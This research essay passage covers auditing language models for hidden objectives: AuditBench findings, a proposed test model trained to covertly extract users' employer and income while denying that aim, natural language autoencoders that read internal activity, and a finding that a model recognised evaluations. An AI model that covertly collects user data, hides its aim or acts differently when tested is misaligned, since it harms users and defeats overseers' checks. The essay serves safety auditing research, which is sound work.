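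The scoring is also generous, because an investigation can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates can't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none.

### Evidence that investigators didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output for evidence of the hidden behaviour, without involving the investigator. Some tools produced good evidence but didn't improve the investigations. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and suggest three reasons for it.

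Investigators never used plain text completion, a useful tool, in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. The helper model narrows this part of the gap by writing a large, varied set of inputs at once.

Tools can also distract investigators. Those who read Petri's summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions as those who had only chat, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Changes meant to make models honest were also distracting, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have.

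The third difficulty is forming the right hypothesis. Petri's summaries directly described one model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but investigators took this for sycophancy. An auditor could easily make a similar mistake after reading that the insomnia agent "shows a warm interest in the user's working life". The description contains the evidence, but the auditor also has to ask whether sleep advice requires those details about the user's work.

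An auditor who already suspects over-collection avoids some of this difficulty, because they can start by counting the facts an agent obtains instead of considering every possible fault. AuditBench's success rates may therefore underestimate how well such an auditor would do, at least when the behaviour appears in the conversations tested.

### A test model that gathers information

None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours involves covertly gathering information. The closest is "Emotional Bond", in which the model secretly steers conversations towards emotional connection so that the user becomes attached. Such a model may well draw out personal facts, but that is not its aim. It is also easy to catch because the behaviour appears in most replies, whereas an information-gathering agent might need to use only one question in a 30-question interview.

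Researchers could build the missing model with AuditBench's method. They would first describe the behaviour, for example that a sleep coach tries to learn the user's employer and approximate income whenever she mentions stress. AuditBench taught behaviours with either 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents. Its example conversations had only two turns, which is too short for questions to drift from the stated purpose, so the new conversations would need perhaps 20 turns.

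To teach the model an aim and not just a habit, the training examples should include several ways of finding out the employer, such as asking about the commute, colleagues and working hours. The researchers would leave out other ways, such as asking about health insurance. If the trained model then asked about health insurance to find out the employer, it would have extended the aim beyond its examples, as the 2025 model did with the five held-out errors. A final round of training would teach the model to deny having the aim.

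The researchers would then have to check for side effects. The data error in AuditBench caused some models to continue past the end of their reply and write the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts sampled before the correction. The same fault would make an information-gathering model invent users' answers about employers, which an automatic count could include as real disclosures.

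Auditors should receive this model along with two others, without being told which is which: one trained only to end its messages with personal questions, and one trained on ordinary conversations. They could run all three with the simulated users from the table on habits and objectives and compare the facts each model collected. Testing the ordinary model would show how often the auditors raise false alarms, and testing the model with the habit would show whether they can tell over-asking from a hidden aim. Some simulated users should never mention stress, because otherwise the auditors couldn't discover what triggers the questions.

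The result would still be a best case for detection. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a narrow behaviour deliberately trained into a model may leave clearer traces than one that emerges gradually.

### Reading internal activity

The most promising recent tool, the *natural language autoencoder*, translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. One copy of the model describes a piece of the activity, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on the model from the 2025 auditing game, with an AI agent as the auditor.

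In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor found the hidden objective 12–15% of the time with the new tool and without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. This is progress on the problem the fourth team could not solve, though the auditor still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The new tool mainly helped the auditor connect odd behaviours to their common cause, and did not significantly increase the number it found.

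The descriptions sometimes include details that aren't in the conversation, so the researchers look for repeated themes and check them by other methods. An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a small model in which the tool started from implausible statements. It reconstructed the internal activity almost as accurately as usual, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

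Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions can reveal traits the model could infer about the user, such as gender or occupation. An auditor could therefore read descriptions of the insomnia agent's activity just before it asks about work. A mention of shift work would suggest an ordinary reason for the question, while repeated references to finding out the user's employer would suggest an aim. A reference to her occupation alone proves little, because a good sleep coach might also consider it.

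On 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, the tool's descriptions also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being evaluated, compared with under 1% of real conversations. This is a problem for tests that use simulated users, because an agent that recognises a test might treat those users differently from real ones, even if its replies never mention a test.

Anthropic's interpretability team once concentrated on fully understanding how models work, but now favours research likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss more. Some of Anthropic's working monitors already use tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable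 enough to be the main defence. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

All these white-box tools require access to the model's internal activity. An operator that runs an open model on its own server has this access, but one that rents a commercial model usually depends on the developer for it. A natural language autoencoder also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of *tokens* (words or parts of words) for every piece of activity it describes. An auditor could reduce the computation by examining only the moment before each question, which would mean about 31 descriptions for an interview like those in Guven and colleagues' study.
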